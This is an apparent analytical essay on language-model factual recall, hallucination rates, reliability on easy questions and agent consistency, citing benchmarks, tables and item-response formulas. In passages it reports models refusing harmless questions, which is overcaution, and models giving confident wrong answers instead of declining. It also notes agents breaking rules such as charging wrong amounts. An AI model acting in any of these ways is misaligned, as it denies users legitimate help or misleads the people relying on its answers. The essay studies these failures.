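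| Tier | Example of what the questions ask | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1,600 billion | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 97% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 96% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 51% | 81% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| 4 | Research field of Peter Druschel | 26% | 57% | 96% | 94% | 98% |
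| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 3% | 22% | 84% | 91% | 94% |
| 6 | Research field of Jeffrey Helt | 1% | 5% | 46% | 60% | 72% |
| 7 | Country of Tadekho Hill | 1% | 2% | 18% | 20% | 22% |

DeepSeek's score is with reasoning turned on. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models.

Across 93 open models of known size, the average score over the seven tiers closely followed

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(N),

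where N is the number of parameters in billions (R² = 0.91). A tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. The formula gives 39 percent for 8 billion parameters and 75 percent for 1,600 billion. These numbers depend on giving each tier equal weight, so a test with more questions from tier 7 would show slower progress.

Within a tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy on tier i = L / (1 + e^(−k(log N − m))).

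L is the accuracy at which a tier levels off, k is how steeply accuracy rises, and m is the model size at which accuracy is halfway to L. Each tier has its own values, and m is larger for rarer facts. As models grow, their accuracy levels off on one tier while it is still rising on the next. The average of the seven staggered curves therefore looks roughly like a straight line, although the individual curves are not straight.

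The larger Llama model scores 30 points higher than the smaller one on tier 3, but only one point higher on tier 7. Failures will therefore almost disappear from a fixed list of tier 3 questions, but anyone who keeps looking for facts that the best model doesn't know will still find them.

The error rate an employer sees depends on how often each kind of question comes up. Suppose that 90 percent of an office's questions are like those in tier 3, 9 percent like those in tier 5 and 1 percent like those in tier 7. Switching from the larger Llama model to GPT-5.5 Pro would cut the office's error rate from 25 percent to 3 percent. In an archive where every question was like those in tier 7, the same switch would still leave 78 percent of answers wrong, down from 98 percent.

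Extending a trend within one tier is also risky. Among the open models, a tenfold increase in size added only eight points on tier 6, because most of them were still at the flat bottom of the curve, yet GPT-5.5 Pro scored 72 percent on that tier. Tier 7 looks just as flat now but may not stay flat.

### Why reasoning improves faster than memory

Li argues that better training can reduce the number of parameters a model needs to learn a method, such as multiplication, but not the number it needs to learn arbitrary facts, such as the founding year of Eliot, Maine.

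If this is right, newer models should reason better than older ones of the same size without knowing more rare facts. Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to +0.33). If capability per parameter doubled about every 3.5 months, as the "densing law" holds, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of a fixed size improved by about two points a month.

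The interval doesn't rule out slow progress. At its upper end, accuracy would rise by about four points a year, and matching the gain from a tenfold increase in model size would take nearly four years. At the central estimate, it would take more than nine years.

Two readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, reran an earlier version of the analysis in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). They allowed for differences between companies, left out the landmark models and changed the scoring, and still found no meaningful trend at fixed size. But they found serious problems with the questions, flagging 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers.

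Li also used the test to estimate the sizes of closed models, but those estimates were unreliable. Sturb and LawrenceC's corrections cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and Li's revised paper puts it at 4.7 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the original paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review, and that the method can't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The finding about time is more reliable because it uses only models whose sizes are public.

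### How much room facts take

Specifying one of M equally likely possibilities takes log2(M) bits. A directory of 10 million companies might list each company's founding year (9 bits), its home town out of about 33,000 (15 bits) and its industry out of 64 (6 bits). That is 30 bits per company and 300 million bits in total. Li cites estimates that models store between two and four bits per parameter, so storing the directory would take between 75 million and 150 million parameters. Better reasoning would reduce that number only if the entries followed some pattern.

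But a model with a trillion parameters could hold more than 6,000 such directories, even at two bits per parameter. Few jobs need nearly that many facts. Limited storage prevents any model from holding every fact, but it doesn't explain why a very large model lacks a particular one.

An older experiment also suggests that capacity isn't the only constraint. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained existing models directly on 46 million facts from Wikidata. Picking one of the 10.5 million entities in the data takes about 23 bits, so all the answers together take roughly 1.1 billion bits. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, enough to store about 26 billion bits. After training, it scored 82 percent on a measure that gives partial credit, and it still did worse on facts about entities that seldom appeared in the data. Pretraining had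 already used some of the model's capacity, but probably not the 96 percent it would take to leave too little for these facts.

How often a model sees a fact seems to matter well before the model runs out of room to store more. Developers could show models rare facts more often, but they may not think it worth doing. One commenter on the replication doubted that training on very obscure knowledge would be as worthwhile as training on synthetic data or on problems with checkable answers.

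Further training can also help a model use what it has already stored. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and for sentences whose subject and object often appear together in Wikipedia. Six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters improved on all five tests of factual recall, without access to Wikipedia when they answered. The average gain was 8.1 points on PopQA but only 2.3 points on SimpleQA, where the four models with published starting scores had begun below 6 percent. The improvement fits the earlier finding that models store facts they can't readily recall, and the smaller gain on SimpleQA suggests that this training helps little when a model has stored few of the relevant facts. Similarly, Li found that extended reasoning helped most on tiers 3 and 4 and not at all on tier 7.

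### How far the tiers can be trusted

Li used models to sort the questions into tiers, and the sorting itself produced some of the pattern in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94 percent on tier 6 means little because a question entered that tier only if Gemini answered it correctly. Li also dropped about 15 percent of candidate questions because a smaller landmark model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. Predicting each model from the others hardly weakened the fit (R² = 0.907), but that check still excluded the discarded questions. The link between size and recall is probably real, since other studies found it with different questions, but it is likely messier than an R² of 0.91 suggests.

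The scores also don't show how much a cautious model knows, because a model that says it doesn't know scores zero, the same as one that invents an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62 percent, down from 74 percent for the older Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 percent of tier 5 questions, compared with 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

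The hard questions also have little to do with most jobs. In tiers 5 to 7, 43 percent of the questions are about individual computer scientists, and many of the others are about rivers, bridges and founding years. A claims clerk, for example, might never need any of these facts at work.

*AA-Omniscience*, a test from the AI evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, is closer to paid work. It began with 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health, business and software engineering. GPT-5.5 scored 57 percent when it was the most accurate model. Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 67 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 79 percent on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. These are large gains in well under a year. The companies keep their models' sizes secret, so the gains could come from larger models, better recall or both.

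### Looking facts up

A model with a search tool needs only to find and read a fact, so how often the fact appeared in training should matter much less. But the model may still lack the skill to use what it finds. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James et al., 2025) tested small models on words that were rare in their training text. In one task, a model had to prefer a sentence such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" to "The boat is sleeping on the mat". In others, it had to choose the grammatical form of a word. A simple look-up method helped almost all the models with meaning but not with grammar. These models had only about 150 million parameters, and current models don't have this trouble with English grammar. But a model might similarly find the text of an unfamiliar tax rule and still apply it wrongly.

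Search can also return a source that is out of date. While checking obscure questions against the web, Li found that Wikidata's entries were correct for roughly 95 percent of founding years, 50 percent of film screenwriters and 25 percent of organisations' headquarters. Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, though it had moved to San Jose in 2019. The percentages are rough because they come from only about 120 checks across many kinds of fact, but it makes sense that addresses, unlike founding years, go out of date.

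In other cases the source is correct but is about a different place or thing with the same name. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. A search engine will return results for either, and the model may not detect the ambiguity.

Suppose a search finds the right page 90 percent of the time, and a model reads the page correctly 98 percent of the time. If the page is right 95 percent of the time, as with founding years, the model answers correctly in 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 84 percent, of cases. If the page is right only 25 percent of the time, as Li found for headquarters, the model answers correctly in 22 percent of cases. A larger memory would do little to improve either figure, but a better database would help a lot.

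A search tool can find a supplier's discount in a private email only if the employer has connected the mailbox and given the model permission to read it. A more capable model doesn't solve this problem of access and security. Other facts aren't written down anywhere, such as why a long-standing customer always gets an extra week to pay. An AI agent could ask a colleague, as a new employee would, but somebody would still have to know the answer.

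### Not knowing and guessing

When a model lacks a fact, it can decline to answer or make something up. Making something up is called hallucination, and one explanation is that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes this argument about tests, noting that a model should attempt every question if wrong answers aren't penalized.

The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the chance that a guess is right. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing earns p on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so even a one-in-500 guess at a founding year is worth making. If a wrong answer instead costs λ points, guessing earns

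p − λ(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure. With a penalty of 9 points, it should be more than 90 percent sure. Developers who want a model to be cautious about medical doses could use a high penalty in training, and a lower one for pub quizzes.

Li's results fit this account, since models differ far more in how often they guess than one would expect from what they know. On tier 6, GPT-4.1 mini answered 25 percent of questions correctly and 74 percent wrongly, so it almost never declined. The newer GPT-5 mini answered 7 percent correctly and 3 percent wrongly. It may have withheld some correct answers, but it made about 25 times fewer errors. Error rates also varied with the kind of fact. Models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 percent of questions about years, compared with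 less than 1 percent for capitals, probably because any four-digit number looks plausible.

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50 percent therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

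Leading models differed widely on this measure in late 2026. The lowest rate was 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis reported 11 percent for Carbon at high effort and 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The following month, it reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

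The most knowledgeable model doesn't have the lowest hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model doesn't get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Claude Fable 5.2 has 79 percent accuracy and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 12 percent of all questions wrongly and failed to get 21 percent right, for a hallucination rate of about 57 percent. A tiny model can have a lower rate by declining nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, once had the lowest rate of all, at 1 percent.

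Developers can reduce guessing quickly without teaching a model more facts. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the guessing rate on its test fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI seems to have made no further progress since, as the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 percent, though the test questions had changed in the meantime. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones when the test first appeared, and the best net score was 13.

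Companies' own figures can look very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then changed it to 2 percent. Rates of 2 percent and 51 percent for the same model can't be measuring the same thing. An employer comparing models needs to know which questions each developer used and what it divided the errors by.

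### Passing uncertain questions to a person

Guessing matters for employment because when a model answers "I don't know" instead of guessing, the employer can see which cases need a person. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 800 of 1,000 questions, and the first guesses on 4 percent of the other 200 while the second guesses on 59 percent. The first model would make 8 guesses and the second 118.

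| | Guesses on 4% of what it doesn't know | Guesses on 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 118 |
| Questions it passes to a person | 192 | 82 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 1% | 13% |

The second model leaves fewer than half as many questions for a person to answer as the first, but its answers need far more checking. If an employer can tolerate only eight errors, a person would have to find 110 of the model's 118 mistakes without knowing where they are, which would mean checking about 93 percent of its answers, chosen at random. Checking a fact usually means looking it up, so it may take as long as answering from scratch. At six minutes per question, the person would spend about 94 hours on the second model's work, including the questions it left unanswered, and 19 hours on the first's. The first model therefore saves the employer about 80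 percent of the work and the second about 6 percent, even though both have the same factual knowledge.

This only works if the model is unsure when it is wrong. The shop's assistant may be quite confident when it quotes the usual 30 days for returns instead of the shop's own 17. A warning from outside the model could help with some confident errors. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24 percent were correct when the subject and object never appeared together in a large body of text, and 81 percent when they appeared together at least 20 times. An employer could use such counts to decide which sentences to check first, but it couldn't safely skip the best-supported ones, because 19 percent of those were still wrong.

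## Whether better models become reliable on easy tasks

In 2023 even the best models made mistakes on the easiest questions. By November 2026 the best ones made almost none on short, easy questions about text. They still make more mistakes on questions with pictures, and their reliability as agents, on longer tasks, seems to have improved more slowly.

### No safe region in 2023

The best-known pessimistic result comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and small clerical jobs such as reformatting a list. They rated each question's difficulty as the percentage of people an average person would expect to fail it, and worded each kind of question in 15 ways.

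Models did better on the questions that people expected to be easier, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. Only science came close to being an exception, with GPT-4 almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. A model of that time might add 50-digit numbers correctly but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", even if it got the same sum right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

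The paper's title is easy to misread, because larger models did give more correct answers and depended less on how a question was worded. But where older models had avoided a question or produced something that wasn't an answer, newer ones gave a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers often accepted the wrong ones. Model errors and checking errors were both rare only for easy additions and for many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify. This is a problem for an employer who plans to have clerks catch a model's mistakes.

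The geography test may also have had few easy questions. For example, naming the largest city within 27 kilometres of Toronto scored 92 out of 100 for difficulty.

The study left out models that use tools or write out their reasoning. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar errors from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview. These examples show that the errors still happened, but not how often. In mid-2025, Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models still failed simple problems that took many steps, often because of a mistake in an intermediate step.

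### Sixteen right answers in a row

The best recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published on 24 November 2026. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill but change the names, the order or the layout. In one family, the model sees coloured writing and has to name the colours of certain letters, such as the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers gave 18 models six attempts at every question, without tools.

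Their main measure is family pass^4, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. If a model gets a question right on c of its six attempts, the chance that four attempts picked from those six are all right is

pass^4 = c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3).

This value is 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 if three or fewer are. A family's score is the product of the values for its four questions, and the model's score is the average over the 136 families. The measure is strict, since one mistake in a family's 24 attempts cuts that family's score from 1 to 1/3.

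The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on one attempt but scored between 80.5 and 92.4 percent on family pass^4. Cheaper models did far worse. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, got 68.7 percent right on one attempt but scored 18.6 percent on family pass^4. More expensive models didn't always score higher, though. Google's mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon (85.8 percent) beat its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon (80.5 percent). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0 percent, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

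Kelly and colleagues contrast these scores with family pass@4, which was 100 percent for nearly all the leading models, and conclude that models seldom fail for lack of ability. I'm less sure, because family pass@4 requires only one right answer in 16. A model gets full marks for a family if it answers any one of the four questions correctly on half its attempts, even if it can't answer the other three.

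### Mistakes cluster on particular questions

If every attempt at every question carried the same independent risk of error, a model that is right 97.8 percent of the time would get 16 right in a row with a probability of

0.978^16 ≈ 0.70.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which has that accuracy, scored 92.4 percent, so its mistakes must be concentrated somewhere. The fourth column below helps show where. It uses each model's measured pass^4 on single questions, which accounts for some questions being harder than others. It assumes independence only between the four questions in a family.

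| Model | Right on one attempt | Family pass^4 if all errors were independent | If only the four questions were independent | Measured family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 6% | 34% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 14% | 25.6% |
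| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

For the leading models, most of the difference between the third column and the last comes from failing the same question repeatedly. Failing one question is a poor predictor of failing the others in its family. In most families where a leading model made any mistakes, it made them all on one question and always answered the other three correctly.

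GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the earlier model A, which always fails the same tasks. Astra got about 2 percent of the questions wrong on all four attempts, and its results varied between attempts on only 0.4 percent. Repeating a question would therefore hardly help, but rewording it might. One failure also wouldn't justify an employer keeping the model away from a whole type of task, because the model will probably get the next task of that type right.

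Different models tend to fail the same questions, which limits how many of one model's errors a second model can catch. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That question accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three accounted for 11 in total. Some shared failures may be mistakes in the answer key. An audit by another model flagged 3 percent of the wrong answers as possibly correct. These cases are about 0.3 percent of all attempts, but if they were spread evenly across models, they would make up around an eighth of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors.

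### Questions chosen because models failed them

These figures don't estimate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven models did.

Suppose one in 50 of the easy questions people really ask would have passed this filter. A later model that fails 2 percent of the selected questions might then fail only 0.04 percent of all easy questions, or one in 2,500, if it gets the rest right. But it might get some of the rest wrong, and a test built from the failures of models available in mid-2026 would miss any mistakes that are new to later models.

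The test has a limited human baseline. Four people answered each original question with pen and paper, without a calculator or search engine, and were right 90.8 percent of the time on the questions that stayed in the test. Twelve of the 18 models did better on a single attempt, even though the researchers had chosen questions on which models make mistakes and removed those that fewer than three of the four people could answer.

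Nobody measured family pass^4 for people, because each person answered each question once and saw none of the variants. If human errors were independent, 90.8 percent accuracy would give a score of 21 percent. The models' results show that this kind of calculation can give a score far below the real one, so we don't know whether people are more consistent than the best models. People may also be better at catching their mistakes. Someone who has miscounted the capital letters in a sentence will often notice on a second look, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra mostly repeats its errors.

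### Pictures improve less with reasoning

Misread pictures account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, partly because 58 percent of the questions include a picture. Per question, pictures produced about twice as many wrong answers as text. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element 40 percent of the time.

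On text tasks, the best models come close to the safe region that Zhou and colleagues couldn't find. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 percent on the 40 families that involve arithmetic, sorting, editing text and following strict rules. Under the scoring formula, that score means it made exactly one mistake in 960 attempts. Gemini 4 Neon was right every time on 39 of the 40 families.

These results depend on letting the models reason before they answer. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 29 reasoning tokens per answer at low effort and 6,616 at high effort.

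| Gemini 4 Carbon, family pass^4 | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and rule-following | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Reading pictures | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Across all 18 models, more reasoning raised scores by 28.5 points on questions with strict constraints but only 1.9 points on counting objects. A model that has misread the picture probably reasons from the wrong facts. A claims office that works from typed forms can therefore become more reliable by paying for more reasoning, but this mostly won't help one that works from photographs of dented cars.

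The extra reasoning needn't be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score rose from 74.3 to 92.4 percent when it used 204 tokens per answer instead of 14. An employer who chooses the cheapest setting may still get silly mistakes that the same model could avoid with more reasoning.

### Irrelevant details

Real requests contain more than the facts needed to answer them. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested how irrelevant material affects accuracy by adding a passage of about 37 words to each of 60 microeconomics problems. The passage looked relevant but didn't change the answer. Across 38 models, each run five times on every version, accuracy fell from 58.7 to 46.4 percent, and 37 of the models did worse with the passage.

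These graduate-level problems aren't easy for most people, but the passage lowered accuracy most on the ones the models themselves rated as easy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the quarter they rated easiest and 6.1 points on the quarter they rated hardest. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a model that never solves the plain version of a problem can't do worse when the passage is added. Models never solved the plain version in 42 percent of the hardest-rated cases. When Akimitsu left out all such cases, the link between the drop in accuracy and rated difficulty was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

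Akimitsu also concludes that reasoning gives no protection. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. But the reasoning models started with more right answers and lost 17 percent of them, compared with 31 percent for the others, so they may have been better protected in proportion. Both comparisons are rough because only five models had no reasoning mode.

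The wrong answers were about as likely as the right ones to include a full explanation and to reach a conclusion that followed from the stated reasoning. A supervisor who only checks that an answer is complete and coherent would miss the wrong ones. Models without a reasoning mode also tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so a majority vote across repeated attempts would not correct it.

Small changes to a problem can cause people to make mistakes too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the right answer also changed, and found that people and 46 open models failed in similar ways. In one problem, both people and models tended to miss that the soup gets colder. On the altered riddles, by contrast, people did better than on the originals. Because people may also get an altered problem wrong, a forecaster needs a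 human comparison for each test.

Models still sometimes solve the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one they were given, or accept a false premise, but these failures made up only about 8 percent of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Agents that repeat the same job

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each agent five times on every task in two tests. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from airline customers, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds.

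Over those two years the models became much more accurate, while their overall reliability score rose only a little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The parts of reliability also moved at different speeds:

| Aspect of reliability | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence matches the average success rate | Clearly better |
| Breaking rules, such as charging a wrong amount | Clearly less often |
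| Same result on every run | Little change |
| Telling its own successes from its failures | Better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
| Coping with a reworded request | Modestly better, with large differences between models |

Some of the apparent stagnation comes from the consistency measure, which counts failing every time as consistent. For example, an old agent might always succeed on 40 of 100 tasks and always fail the other 60. Its replacement might always succeed on 60, always fail 10, and succeed on 80 percent of its attempts at the remaining 30. Accuracy would rise from 40 to 84 percent and pass^4 from 40 to 72 percent, so an employer would prefer the new agent, yet outcome consistency would fall from 1.00 to 0.81. This effect may also help explain why small models often matched or beat large ones on consistency.

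The overall score leaves out safety, one of the areas that improved most. The researchers sensibly report safety separately because averaging could hide a rare disaster, but leaving it out makes the overall trend look flatter. The τ-bench results also cover only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors.

Even so, the finding that agents give different results on identical runs is solid. The researchers set the models to choose the most probable token every time where they could, and results still varied because of small differences in how the servers carry out the calculations. Employers therefore can't eliminate intermittent failures just by turning off random sampling.

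*AI's Reliability Gap*, a commentary from June 2026, gives further examples, including a test of customer support at a bank. GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 37 percent of attempts, and it succeeded on all four attempts at about 21 percent of tasks. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded all four times on only about 2 percent of tasks, so most of its successes came on tasks it could do reliably.

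On TaxBench, a set of real tax jobs, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded on about 78 percent of attempts and on all five attempts at about 29 percent of tasks. The second figure matches 0.78^5, which would mean that every task was equally hard for the model, and real tasks rarely are. Someone may have calculated the 29 percent from the average instead of counting the tasks, in which case the true figure is probably higher.

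Some failures are easy to notice. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models as tools for automating medical assessment, with three runs each. Several made no errors in the runs they finished but did not finish all three. An employer can detect an unfinished job and start it again, so this kind of failure costs much less than a wrong refund.

*AI's Reliability Gap* argues that AI will probably stay unreliable well into the future, but says there is little evidence on how reliability changes as models grow. The results on short questions five months later suggest that reliability is improving faster than the essay predicted. They don't settle whether this is also true of agents, since the newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5 and others of its generation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts on about half of the office tasks in ShellBench, which shows that agents remain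 much less dependable than models answering a single question.

### How fast the failures are shrinking

Kelly and colleagues also ran older models on the same questions, which allows a comparison between generations. "Mixed results" in the table means that a model got some of its four attempts at a question right and others wrong, so this column measures intermittent failure.

| Developer | Model, oldest first | Wrong on one attempt | Wrong on all four attempts | Mixed results |
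|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5* | 15.5% | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8* | 28.7% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.3% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 16.4% | 7.8% | 19.1% |
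| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 5.9% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |

The researchers used the models marked with an asterisk to select questions, so their error rates are too high for a fair comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra still makes only about a sixth as many errors as Sol. GPT-5.5 was used to select questions in May and June 2026, so the whole improvement at OpenAI took about half a year.

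Intermittent failures on short questions have fallen fastest at OpenAI and Google. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, intermittent failures fell by a factor of 24, while consistent failures, where the model got a question wrong on all four attempts, fell by a factor of four. OpenAI made no progress on consistent failures between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, both kinds of failure fell at about the same rate.

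Mistakes in reading pictures were more common to begin with, but they are also falling quickly. Between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Neon, family pass^4 rose from 21 to 77 percent on reading pictures and from 81 to 98 percent on arithmetic and rule-following. Nobody has repeated the test of irrelevant passages on successive generations of models, so it is not known whether that kind of failure is becoming rarer.

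For jobs that tolerate very few errors, tests of this size will soon be too small to show further progress. One mistake in 960 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of either one in 200 or one in 5,000. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no mistakes.

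## What item-response models can and cannot infer from failures on easy items

An AI system's failure rate shows how often it gets things wrong, but not what a mistake implies about its ability on other tasks. Examiners face the same problem when a candidate solves the hard questions and misses an easy one, and they commonly use item-response models to handle it. When applied to AI, these statistical models rank systems well and predict success on further test questions fairly well. But they reveal little about slips on easy questions unless someone measures those slips separately, and nobody seems to have connected the models to employment.

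### Building the formula

The simplest version, the Rasch model, uses one number for the test-taker and one for the question:

P = σ(θ − b)

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Software estimates every θ and b together from a table of right and wrong answers. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50 percent, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. P depends only on the gap between θ and b, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. An ability of 3 can therefore be interpreted only relative to the questions' difficulties.

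If several systems answer the same questions, their ability estimates in the Rasch model depend only on how many they get right. A system that misses only one trivial question therefore gets the same estimate as one that misses only the hardest question.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, a, which sets how sharply a question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones:

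P = σ(a(θ − b))

Two more parameters allow for luck and carelessness. The lower asymptote, c, is the success rate of someone who doesn't know the answer, such as 25 percent on a question with four options. The upper asymptote, d, is the highest success rate that any ability can reach. Pavlech and Martinková (2024), in *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis*, show that the full formula is equivalent to a process with two steps. The test-taker is able to solve the question with probability σ(a(θ − b)). An able test-taker then answers correctly with probability d, and any other test-taker with probability c. Adding the two routes to a right answer gives

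P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Setting c = 0 and d = 1 gives the two-parameter model, and also setting a = 1 gives the Rasch model. The table shows what each parameter does.

| Ability minus difficulty | Rasch | a = 2 | a = 1, c = 0.25 | a = 1, c = 0.25, d = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 28.6% | 28.5% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 94.5% |
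| 5 | 99.3% | >99.9% | 99.5% | 97.5% |

Only in the last column does the success rate stay below 98 percent however able the test-taker is.

### Why easy questions reveal little about ability

Statisticians measure how much an answer narrows down θ with a quantity called information. De Rizzo Meneghetti and Aquino Junior (2017), in *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim*, give the formula for all four parameters:

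I = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)² × P(1 − P)).

With a = 1, c = 0 and d = 1, the information a question provides about a model's ability simplifies to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question with a 50 percent chance provides 0.25 units of information, while one with a 99 percent chance provides 0.0099. A tester therefore needs about 25 times as many of the easier questions to estimate ability equally well.

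Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. To get a standard error of 0.3, a tester needs 45 questions that the test-taker has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, or about 1,120 questions with a 99 percent chance. Allowing for slips makes easy questions even less useful. If ability is 5 units above difficulty, lowering d, the maximum probability of a correct answer, from 1 to 0.98 cuts the information by a factor of four, because many of the failures then have nothing to do with ability.

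Efficient tests therefore avoid easy questions. In a computerized adaptive test, software re-estimates a candidate's ability after every answer and can then pick the question that would reveal the most about it, so a strong candidate sees few easy ones. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it leaves almost no data on how often strong candidates get easy questions wrong.

### What one failure means

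Suppose a forecaster sees a model fail an easy question and wants to know which of two models it is. The weaker model's ability is 3 units above the question's difficulty, and the stronger model's is 5 units above. The question has a = 1 and c = 0.

If d = 1, the weaker model fails 4.7 percent of such questions and the stronger one 0.67 percent, a ratio of about 7 to 1. If d = 0.98, the failure rates are 6.6 and 2.7 percent, a ratio of only 2.5 to 1. A forecaster who started with even odds on which model was answering, and then saw one failure, should be 88 percent sure it was the weaker model in the first case and 71 percent sure in the second.

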